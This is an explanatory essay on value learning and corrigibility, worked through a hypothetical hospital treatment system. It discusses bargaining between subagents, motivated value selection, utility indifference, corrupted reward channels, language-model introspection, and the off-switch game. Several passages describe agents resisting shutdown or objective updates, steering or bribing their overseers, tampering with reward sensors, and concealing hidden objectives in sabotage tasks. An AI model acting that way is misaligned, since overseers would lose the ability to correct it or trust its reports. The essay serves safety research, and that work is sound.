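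In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the opposite. A robot that gave their utilities equal, fixed weights would always halve the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. But suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it beforehand to a certain half. The fixed-weight policy is therefore not Pareto optimal.

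The paper's main theorem describes the policies that are. At each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under principal 1's beliefs, given the machine's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility principal 1 would expect from the action. The other terms are the same for principal 2. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1, so the robot gives Alice the cake. When the principals share all their beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

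Desai and colleagues tried this on a small grid that simulates a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted the machine to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves fail. In a run where every move succeeded, the machine set out for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplies principal 1's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight multiply it by about 6. In another run the first move failed. Principal 1 had ruled that out, so its weight fell to zero and stayed there.

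Desai and colleagues point out that a principal who loses out from such a change may be tempted to end the cooperation. In simulations based on principal 2's beliefs, its expected reward stayed high until the machine turned away from goal 2, then dropped sharply. A Pareto optimal agreement can therefore appeal to everyone at the start and still need enforcement later.

The weights change much as probabilities do in ordinary updating. The proof uses a hidden coin to decide whether the machine is in a world that fits principal 1's beliefs and rewards principal 1's goal, or in one that does the same for principal 2. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for how the coin landed. This treats each principal's beliefs and values as a unit, as in the case of the corrupted module.

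For parts that are estimators, the package is usually a mistake. Suppose the hospital's discharge module starts with a weight of 0.45 and its follow-up module with 0.55. The discharge module gives a winter without an epidemic a probability of 0.1, the follow-up module gives it 0.9, and no epidemic comes. The weight on reading A falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.495) ≈ 0.08, and the system switches from plan X to plan Y. If the modules were companies that had agreed to this bet, the follow-up module would have won fairly. But the absence of an epidemic has not changed what the managers meant by "cured". Ordinary updating would increase the system's trust in the follow-up module's forecasts. It would raise the credence in reading B only to the extent that modules that forecast well also tend to understand instructions well.

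### When every part gains by joining

Lee and colleagues ask when all the parts of a system are better off for belonging to it. They represent a part as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, and define its welfare from an outcome o as log Pᵢ(o). A part gains by joining when its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution P than under its own distribution. We can check this condition, using natural logarithms, for two parts that agree on their favourite outcome.

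| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected welfare of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 alone | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Part 2 alone | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

Both parts gain under logarithmic pooling, because it makes their shared favourite more likely. Both lose under linear pooling, which moves probability to outcomes they dislike without making their favourite any more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one part better off without making another worse off. They write a part's gain as

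H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H measures how spread out a distribution is and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A linear average is at least as spread out as the parts are on average, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive.

With only two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling cannot make every part better off. Suppose one part gives recovery a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.8, and the pool gives it about 0.71. Both parts consider recovery more likely than not, so both do better as its probability rises. Pooling therefore helps the part at 0.6 and hurts the part at 0.8. If the parts favour opposite outcomes, any pool between them is worse for both. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues show that there are groups of any size in which every part strictly gains, though in other groups no choice of weights achieves this. A part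 can also gain while a smaller part inside it loses.

The implications of these results for a real system depend on whether log-probability is a sensible measure of welfare. Lee and colleagues choose it because neural networks are usually trained to maximise the log-probability of their data. A language model's distribution over the next word also determines its action, so there is some reason to treat its predictions as preferences. There is no such reason for the follow-up module. It predicts that 80 per cent of patients on plan X will have symptoms after a year, and this measure would count that prediction as a preference for relapse.

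The comparison also assumes that a part on its own would pick outcomes at random according to its distribution. A part that could choose outcome 1 every time would have a welfare of log 0.9 ≈ −0.105, and would lose by joining the pool in the table. Lee and colleagues describe the theory as a mathematical baseline that does not depend on finding such parts inside a trained model. The theory defines precisely what it would mean for parts to consent, but it does not show that a network's components have interests that make their consent necessary.

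### Committees with vetoes

A part can affect the outcome even if all it can do is block changes. John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), considers a committee that changes course only if no member objects. Suppose each hospital module can veto any change that lowers the score on its own reading. If the hospital is using plan W, which scores 30 under A and 10 under B, both modules will approve a move to X, Y or Z. After that, one module or the other will veto any move among those three, because each move lowers the score under one of the readings. The hospital therefore ends up with whichever of the three is proposed first.

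No ordinary utility function describes such a committee, since it prefers X when it has X and Y when it has Y. But the committee never makes a series of changes that returns it to where it started, and never accepts a change that leaves everyone worse off. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and suggests that people may be better described as committees than as agents with a single utility function.

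He reversed his position in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after another researcher persuaded him that such committees miss opportunities. In the paper's example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and occasionally get the chance to swap it for another. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, so he vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, so he vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes keep them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

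They can do better with a contract made in advance. With some probability, John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and with another probability, David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they will have anchovy as often as before. The contract then replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, a change they both want. Parts can keep gaining from contracts like this until their joint preferences fit a utility function, so a committee that can make such contracts should end up behaving like a single agent.

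The hospital's modules have a similar opportunity if they are stuck on plan Z, because a contract to give plan X to 20 of every 100 patients and plan Y to the rest would be better under both readings. But *Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as informal and notes that it assumes the parts have the same beliefs about future offers. Parts with different beliefs might not find probabilities that both accept, though they could perhaps also make bets with each other. The contract also has to be binding, because the discharge module has no reason to agree to it if the follow-up module can restore its veto whenever the system proposes plan X for a patient.

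Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, takes the party view further in *Coalitional agency*. He starts from the problem that an agent's goals cannot stay fixed while its concepts change. A medieval believer who wants his soul to reach heaven has to drop or adapt that goal if he stops believing in souls. Ngo proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves and that bargain with a general drive to make those goals more systematic. External incentives affect each goal's bargaining position without dominating the outcome. Old goals can then keep some influence over a much more capable agent, as a person's childhood ambitions may.

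Ngo himself raises an objection to each of these assumptions. To bargain, goals would need some awareness of their situation, which he thinks is plausible only for large components such as a whole worldview. Training might change an AI system's goals regardless of any bargains they had made, though the system might influence its training, for example by selecting the data. Nobody enforces agreements between an agent's earlier and later versions. Ngo hopes that an agent would keep its old commitments because it wants its future self to keep its present ones, but he calls the whole account speculative and vague.

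He also draws on Scott Garrabrant's argument that the outcome of a bargain need not satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. This would let a coalition value the agreed mixture of X and Y for its own sake, which a weighted sum cannot do. But coalitions also protect old goals, which is a drawback for a system with one stated objective. If the discharge module misread "cured" on the system's first day, the error should not keep influencing the hospital's decisions just because it is old.

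### Delegates and bargainers

The case for bargaining is stronger in moral philosophy, where there are no managers whose intention settles which theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to trade. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates must not know this, or a majority would have no reason to compromise.

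In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that favours the pork pie, 0.3 in one that favours linguine with clams, 0.1 in one that favours lentil curry, and 0.2 in one that forbids only pork. Her most likely theory recommends the pie, but the 60% of delegates who represent the other theories strongly oppose it. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because no delegates strongly object to it.

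In the hospital, reading A would have 45 delegates and reading B 55. Without a deal, the delegates expect X with probability 0.45 and Y with probability 0.55, for an average of 62.5 patients under A and 42 under B. The delegates for A will refuse plan Z because it scores only 48 under A. Y then wins by 55 votes to 45. But if someone proposed a plan that scored 70 under A and 50 under B, both groups would support it.

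This result would be the same if reading B counted years of life instead of patients, because no delegate compares the two scores. The parliament therefore avoids the common-scale problem and prevents a theory with enormous stakes from dominating every decision.

Newberry and Ord count it as a further advantage that some parliaments can choose compromises that maximising expected value would never select, including options that score below a mixture of the two extremes. Plan Z is one such option. But if the delegates care only about expected scores, the voting rule that Newberry and Ord favour cannot produce such a compromise between two theories. Without a deal, the delegates already expect a mixture of the extremes, so one group or the other would always do better by refusing.

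The parliament can be inconsistent too. It can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it votes on one decision at a time, it can also make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote on all of a person's future decisions would avoid the second problem, but would be far too complex to carry out.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the delegates with a formula, the Nash bargaining solution. With the hospital's credences, it chooses the plan or mixture of plans a that maximises

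(U_A(a) − d_A)^0.45 × (U_B(a) − d_B)^0.55,

where d_A and d_B are the scores the parties would get if they failed to agree. Changing either reading's zero or unit makes no difference to the choice. Nor does splitting reading B into two identical copies and dividing its credence between them.

The result depends heavily on the fallback scores, however. Suppose each reading would get its worst score from any of the three plans if there were no agreement, 40 under A and 20 under B. The formula then gives plan X to 45 of every 100 patients and Y to the other 55. If the fallback is plan Z, the formula gives X to only about 20 and Y to about 80. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories do not literally bargain, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of maximising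 expected choiceworthiness. Identifying the fallback is less of a problem for parts that really hold vetoes, because the system keeps its current plan if they do not agree.

### Parts of a system with a single stated objective

For most designed systems, the estimator view is the better default. The hospital system's modules exist to carry out the managers' instruction, so if one module misreads it, compromising with that module means curing fewer patients in the sense the managers intended. This is clearest when a module's copy of the objective has its sign reversed, because any concession to it then results in fewer cures.

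Bargaining makes more sense if the managers themselves disagree. Suppose two managers wrote the instruction together, one meaning reading A and the other reading B, and neither has authority over the other. There may then be no correct reading to estimate. The modules still have no claims of their own, but each represents a manager who does, and a fair compromise between the managers may be the best available guide to what the system should do.

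A part can also be a bargaining party in practice without having any claim to influence. It may have acquired a local goal during training, and it may control information or equipment that the system needs. The designers should then try to repair it, replace it or limit what it can block. If they can't in time, a bargain may be worthwhile even on unfair terms, much as a hospital might pay a supplier more than a fair price for a drug it needs tonight.

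The designers can learn something about which kind of part they have by giving the discharge module conclusive evidence that the managers meant reading B. An estimator would then rank the plans by reading B. If the module accepts the evidence but still recommends plan X, it is pursuing reading A for its own sake, and more evidence about what the managers meant will not change its recommendation.

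## Finding out which reading is correct

The hospital system does not have to stay in doubt about what "cured" means, because it can ask the managers. If they confirm reading A, it will adopt plan X and cure 90 patients per 100. If they confirm reading B, it will adopt plan Y and cure 60. Before it hears the answer, it therefore expects

0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 60 = 73.5

cures, against 51.5 if it adopts plan X without asking. A reliable answer is worth 22 cures per 100 patients, assuming that one patient counts equally under both readings. If waiting for the managers would cost more than that, because patients get worse in the meantime, the system should go ahead with plan X.

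Asking helps only when the answer changes the plan. Plan X falls 40 cures short of plan Y if reading B is correct, and the system's credence in B is 0.55, so the expected gain from asking is 0.55 × 40 = 22 cures. If its credence in A were 0.99, the expected gain would be only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 cures. The gain is largest when the credence in A is 4/9, where X and Y tie.

Even an unreliable answer can be useful. Suppose the manager on duty has an 80 per cent chance of naming the correct reading, whichever it is. If the system asks him and updates by Bayes' rule, it can expect 64.6 cures, a gain of 13.1. An agent that treats answers as evidence should never expect to do worse by hearing one, provided that asking uses no time or resources, because it can still act as it would have without the answer. But some apparently sensible designs for learning an objective produce agents that prefer not to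 ask.

### Cake or death

*Cake, or death!* describes an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a credence of 0.5. Under the cake goal, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing. Under the death goal, each death is worth 1 and cakes are worth nothing. The agent can make either one cake or three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which goal is right, without penalty, and it will fully accept the answer.

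If the agent does not ask, it values one cake at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses the deaths. If it asks, it considers both answers equally likely. The value of asking depends on the standard it uses to judge what it will do afterwards.

| | Programmer says "cake": one cake | Programmer says "death": three deaths | Average value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
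| Judged by the agent's present mixture of goals | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Judged by the goal that is correct in each world | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

An agent that judges its future actions by its present mixture of goals refuses to ask the programmer which goal is correct. It foresees that the answer "cake" would make it bake a cake, which it now values at only half of what it would after hearing the answer. Designers can easily make this mistake in the algebra. In Dewey's formula, the credence in each goal depends on the world the agent is in. If designers make it depend only on the agent's evidence and action, it stays at 0.5 both in the world where the programmer says "cake" and in the one where he says "death". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, notes that Dewey's own paper mixes the two versions.

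A hospital system with this fault would not ask the managers either. Plan X is worth 51.5 and plan Y 51 under its present mixture, so it values asking at 0.45 × 51.5 + 0.55 × 51 ≈ 51.2. It would pass up an answer worth 22 cures per 100 patients to avoid what it counts as a loss of 0.3.

### Avoiding an answer it can foresee

Judging each world by the goal that is correct there solves this problem but leaves another. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake" if asked. It will keep quiet, because asking leads it to bake one cake, worth 1, whereas if nobody says anything about its goals, its credences stay at 0.5 and it can make three deaths, worth 1.5.

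The agent's credences change when it hears an answer, but not when it learns what the answer would be. This fault can also make an agent too eager to ask. If it could either make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the programmer to say "cake".

In the hospital example, the system would have an incentive to choose whom to ask based on the score it expects. Suppose the finance director will say A, the medical director will say B, and the designers have defined the correct reading as the first one a director confirms. The system expects a score of 90 if it asks the finance director and 60 if it asks the medical director. It will go to the finance director, and would give up anything less than 30 points to reach her first.

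Armstrong uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent using the values it already has to influence which values it will acquire. The agent could question people when they are tired, or ask ambiguous or leading questions. It could also choose its examples. Most people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of it, so an agent that generalises from simple cases could pick the case that supports the values it prefers. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and send its own. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that the agent could choose the order in which it processes its evidence, which programmers would find very hard to detect.

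Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, regards this as one case of a wider inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. He considers an agent that computes its utility function from a learned model of the world. Because the model is approximate, the designers build in a rule that recomputes the function as the model improves. That rule is part of the agent's definition, and the agent did not choose it to raise its utility. An agent that maximises its current function may therefore want to delete the rule. Similarly, an agent that maximises utility subject to constraints has a reason to remove them. If every January the hospital's designers replaced the system's way of counting cures, the system might spend December trying to cancel the update.

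### Learning that the agent cannot steer

The remedy for motivated value selection is that no action may change the credence the agent expects to have in any utility function:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)), for every action a and every candidate function u.

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with a rule for ordinary beliefs. If a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has an infection, a test may raise or lower her credence, but the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must be 30 per cent. If she knew that the test would raise her credence, she should raise it now. Likewise, an agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already be certain of the cake goal. It will then bake one cake whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

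The condition means that the agent's actions cannot influence its prior. By the rules of probability, the average credence in u after an action equals the credence that u is correct given that the agent takes that action. The condition requires this credence to be the same for every action. Something outside the agent's control must therefore determine which goal is correct, and the agent's actions can affect only how much it finds out. The hospital system meets the condition if the correct reading is the one in a contract that the managers signed last year. A finance director who says A whatever the contract contains then gives the system no evidence. Its credence in A stays at 0.45 after it talks to her, so it has no reason to seek her out, though it still has a reason to read the contract.

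Armstrong found that this condition is still too weak for statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but will learn only shortly before it acts whether cakes or deaths are the easy option. If it never asks about its goal, it will make three of whatever is easy, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It foresees that the programmer, if it asks, will say "the right goal is the hard one". It would then make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet asking leaves its expected credence in each goal at 0.5, because it does not know which one is hard. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact h:

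E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

If h is "deaths are easy", asking would lower the credence in the death goal from 0.5 to 0, which the stronger condition rules out. He admits that it is unclear how to design an agent that satisfies this condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

A reader of *Cake, or death!* objected that the foreseen-answer problem comes from a poor definition of a world. In the post, a world contains only what actually happens, so a world in which the agent never asks contains no answer. The reader preferred to define a world by what would happen under each strategy the agent could follow. The world would then include the fact that the programmer would say "cake" if asked, even if the agent never asked. The agent would be certain of the cake goal from the start, and the problem would disappear.

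This seems right for the example, and it supports the same remedy for a different reason, since asking does not change what the programmer would have said. But designers still have to specify the question, the person and the time. If the two hospital directors would give different answers, or if the system could persuade one of them beforehand, "what the managers would say" has several meanings, and the system can again pick the most convenient. In the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference*, a reader similarly argued that there is a true utility function to discover, and that an agent that tampers with the evidence only destroys information about it. Another participant replied that this works only if the agent cannot affect whatever its designers have defined as the true utility function. Designers would learn to define such a function safely only late in development.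 With an early system, it is much easier to refer to an input that the programmers control, and the agent may be able to interfere with that input.

### Indifference and what it costs

Another approach is to compensate the agent for each change of objective, so that it neither seeks nor resists the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* explains this with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that a gift to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. He loses nothing by switching to Oxfam if somebody else gives the malaria charity £9 in his place. Designers can pay an agent directly in utility. When it switches from function u to function v, its overall utility becomes

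U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + constants from earlier changes.

Here u → v means the change goes through, and u → u means it does not. Armstrong gives the second event a clear meaning by letting a random process block the change with a very small probability.

Suppose the hospital system currently holds reading A and expects 90 cures from plan X. If the managers switch it to reading B, it expects 60 cures from plan Y. Its overall utility after the switch is the number of cures under B, minus 60, plus 90. If it does as well as it expected, its utility is 90, the same as it expected without the switch. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues its original reading until the switch and the new one afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening, blocking or redirecting the switch.

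The method has several costs:

- The agent has no motive to learn. The hospital system would be indifferent to an answer worth 22 cures, even if it were free.
- It has no motive to look after the mechanism that updates its objective. It might let the mechanism decay, or create sub-agents without one.
- It gives no weight to what it will value later. If the hospital system knew that it would switch to reading B tomorrow, it would give up any number of cures under B to gain one more under A today.
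- It depends on a correct account of which changes to accept. A reader objected that it would not resist a saboteur who altered its current function. The reply was that it would resist every change that did not come through the approved process, such as certain conversations with certain people, but that leaves the designers to define those conversations.

Designers could give the agent a separate incentive to learn. Armstrong concedes that this would upset the balance, but argues that designers could at least calculate the effect. For an agent that can do the most good by asking questions, indifference looks more like a temporary safeguard than a way to find out what its objective should be.

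### Evidence that passes through the part in doubt

Even an agent that is willing to learn may be unable to trust the answers it gets. Suppose the discharge module handles all the managers' messages and reports "reading A" whatever they write. The rest of the system would learn nothing by asking, however many times it asked, and it could not detect the fault from the reports, because they would look the same if the managers did mean A.

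*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes this problem mathematically. An agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. In state s the agent sees only

observed reward = C_s(true reward),

where C_s describes how that state distorts the signal. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reward. The agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows all the true rewards.

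Without some limit on the corruption, the agent cannot learn which rewards are true. The paper proves that if every pattern of rewards and distortions is possible, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the distortion changes to hide the difference. The agent sees the same signals in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it earns an average of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false and go to bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

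Treating the reward only as evidence of the true reward does not prevent this. The paper considers a Bayesian agent that does so in an easy environment, with no traps, many rewarding states and only a few corrupt ones. In the worst case, the agent settles permanently in a corrupt state, and its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1.

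The agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence against a falsely high reward observed in a corrupt state. The paper proposes decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The table gives the paper's example with two states, at most one of which is corrupt.

| | What the agent sees in state 1 | What it sees in state 2 | True rewards of states 1 and 2 that remain possible |
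|---|---|---|---|
| Each state shows only its own reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0; 0 and 1; 1 and 1 |
| Each state shows both rewards | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the bottom row, the reports could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and the agent knows they are not. More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since a majority of those must then be correct. If the hospital system can check a ward's results through the ward itself, a clinic, family doctors, the pharmacy and a telephone survey, it will get the right answer as long as no more than two of the five are faulty.

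Some sources of evidence are better than others for learning about states the agent is not in. People can tell stories about almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can assess an agent's past behaviour after it has returned to a safe laboratory. Watching what a person does is less informative, because it mostly reveals the value of states within easy reach. The paper gives the case of an agent that sees its supervisor act as if she prefers state 2 whenever the agent is in state 2, and only then. The agent cannot tell whether she really prefers state 2 or its perception is faulty there, so it may stay in the wrong state forever.

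This argument assumes that errors depend on where the agent looks from, not on what it looks at. That is plausible for broken sensors but much less plausible for readings of an objective. All five sources could share an error about what "cured" means, and the majority would then be wrong. The paper says that people's systematic misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

An agent sometimes has a reason of its own not to tamper with its observations. Hibbard describes an agent that scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable, which it can infer from two variables it observes. It can also switch on a device that lets it write its own observations. It infers the hidden variable correctly 99 per cent of the time with the device off, but only half the time with it on, so it leaves the device off. This incentive lasts only while the agent needs fresh observations, and would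 disappear in a fully predictable world once the agent had learned the pattern. The incentive also protects only evidence about the hidden variable, and nothing the agent observes helps it tell whether matching that variable was the right goal.

### Whether language models can report what they have learned to pursue

If a part could accurately report its represented objective, the system could compare the report with what the managers meant. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models can describe behaviours they acquired in fine-tuning, although nobody trained them to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on other models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to manoeuvre a person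 into saying a secret word. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training 100 per cent of the time for risk, 85 per cent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two secret words.

These models had learned to describe themselves after a very small change to a single layer, and adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect. A change that makes a model more likely to choose risk may also make it more likely to produce the word "risk", without the model representing anything about itself. This could explain the results, at least for the one-word questions. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the patterns for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, and suggest that the models may adopt "self-aware personas" for particular contexts instead of having a unified awareness of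 what they do.

A self-report is useful as a check only if it depends on the internal state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when he asked it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. He counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and identified the word correctly.

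Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A report of an injected thought is therefore strong evidence that there is one, but a denial only lowers the probability from, say, 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. The same injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result.

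In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply. The model disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model consults its earlier internal state when judging whether it meant to say something, but it also shows that someone who alters that state can alter the judgement. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that the injections are unlike anything a model meets in ordinary use. Noticing a word is much easier than knowing one's own objective, and newer models may do better or worse than the ones he tested.

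*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge of objectives. It fine-tuned models on randomly generated character preferences, which a model could not guess by common sense. Common sense may explain why most untrained models described their own choices better than chance. A 32-billion-parameter model eventually scored 0.83 for describing its random preferences faithfully, without any training in self-report. Earlier in training, it had acted on the preferences almost as well but had not described them faithfully, so good behaviour does not guarantee a good self-report. Removing the trained layers one at a time gave signs that faithful reports depend on the preferences reaching the right place in the network.

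Training can make self-reports worse. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, but the model's score for listing its constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its verbal reports about particular ingredients were still more accurate than a probe, a simple program that tries to read the constraint from the model's internal activity, so the paper does not conclude that the model had lost all access to what it had learned. A module might likewise answer "Do you count relapses?" correctly and still leave relapses out when asked to list what it counts.

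Models may also not know themselves better than others could know them. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and took this as evidence of privileged access. The later *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives reason for caution. It compared models' statements about themselves with what they did, for example by asking whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. In one case, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's correct answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Training improved the models' self-reports, but tests across models suggested that they had become better at predicting behaviour, rather than gaining special access to its causes.

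*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. Researchers who compare its new predictions with its old behaviour will overstate its self-knowledge, so they need to test the behaviour again after training. In one set of tests, models' self-reports improved after training, but so did predictions based on the average behaviour of other models. Part of the apparent gain came from the models becoming more typical.

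A model may also conceal the objective it is pursuing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them when questioned. The models became more likely to reveal details of hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when instructed to conceal them. This is encouraging for developers who suspect deliberate concealment, but it would not help with a module that has sincerely misread its instructions, because that module is not hiding anything.

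The hospital's engineers could measure how far to trust such reports by training some copies of a module on reading A and others on reading B, then checking how often each copy names its own reading. They should also have every copy rank the treatment plans after training, to check that the training worked as intended. If the real module then reports that it follows reading B but ranks plan X above plan Y, they should give more weight to the ranking, because it determines which treatment patients receive.

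## When to accept correction from outside

Besides answering the system's questions, the hospital's managers can overrule its choice of plan, switch it off or rewrite its objective. Deference means letting them do this even when the system estimates that another course would be better. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent that is certain of its objective usually has a reason to resist, since it cannot pursue that objective while it is off, but one that doubts its objective may have a reason to give way, because the people who intervene may know something it does not.

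### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the question as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility, but does not know how much utility, U, its proposed action would give her. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting her, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
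- It can tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human who knows U will stop the robot only if U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

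This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the hospital currently uses plan Y, the system proposes plan X, and switching the system off would leave plan Y in place. As before, changing to plan X gains 50 cures per 100 patients if reading A is correct and loses 40 if reading B is correct. Weighted by the credences, the gain is 22.5 and the loss is 22. Δ is the smaller of these, so waiting is worth 22 cures per 100 patients, the same as a reliable answer from the managers.

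The robot has this incentive only because the human's decision depends on U. If only lightning could trip the switch, waiting would give the robot a random mixture of U and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two.

### When the human makes mistakes

Asking for advice cannot hurt an agent that is free to ignore it, but deferring to a human can, because the human's decision is final. Suppose the manager on duty decides correctly with probability p, whichever reading is correct. The system expects to gain p × 22.5 − (1 − p) × 22 cures by waiting for her and 0.5 by adopting plan X at once, so it should wait if she is right more than about 51 per cent of the time. This threshold rises as the system grows more confident about which reading is correct.

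| Credence in reading A | Expected gain from adopting plan X at once | How often the manager must be right to make waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 41 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 49.1 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 50 | Always |

Suppose the system has a credence of 0.9 in reading A and the manager is right 90 per cent of the time. If it only asked for her opinion and she objected to plan X, its credence in A would fall to 0.5 and it would still prefer X. It would expect 0.9 fewer cures from giving her the final decision than from going ahead with X.

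Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

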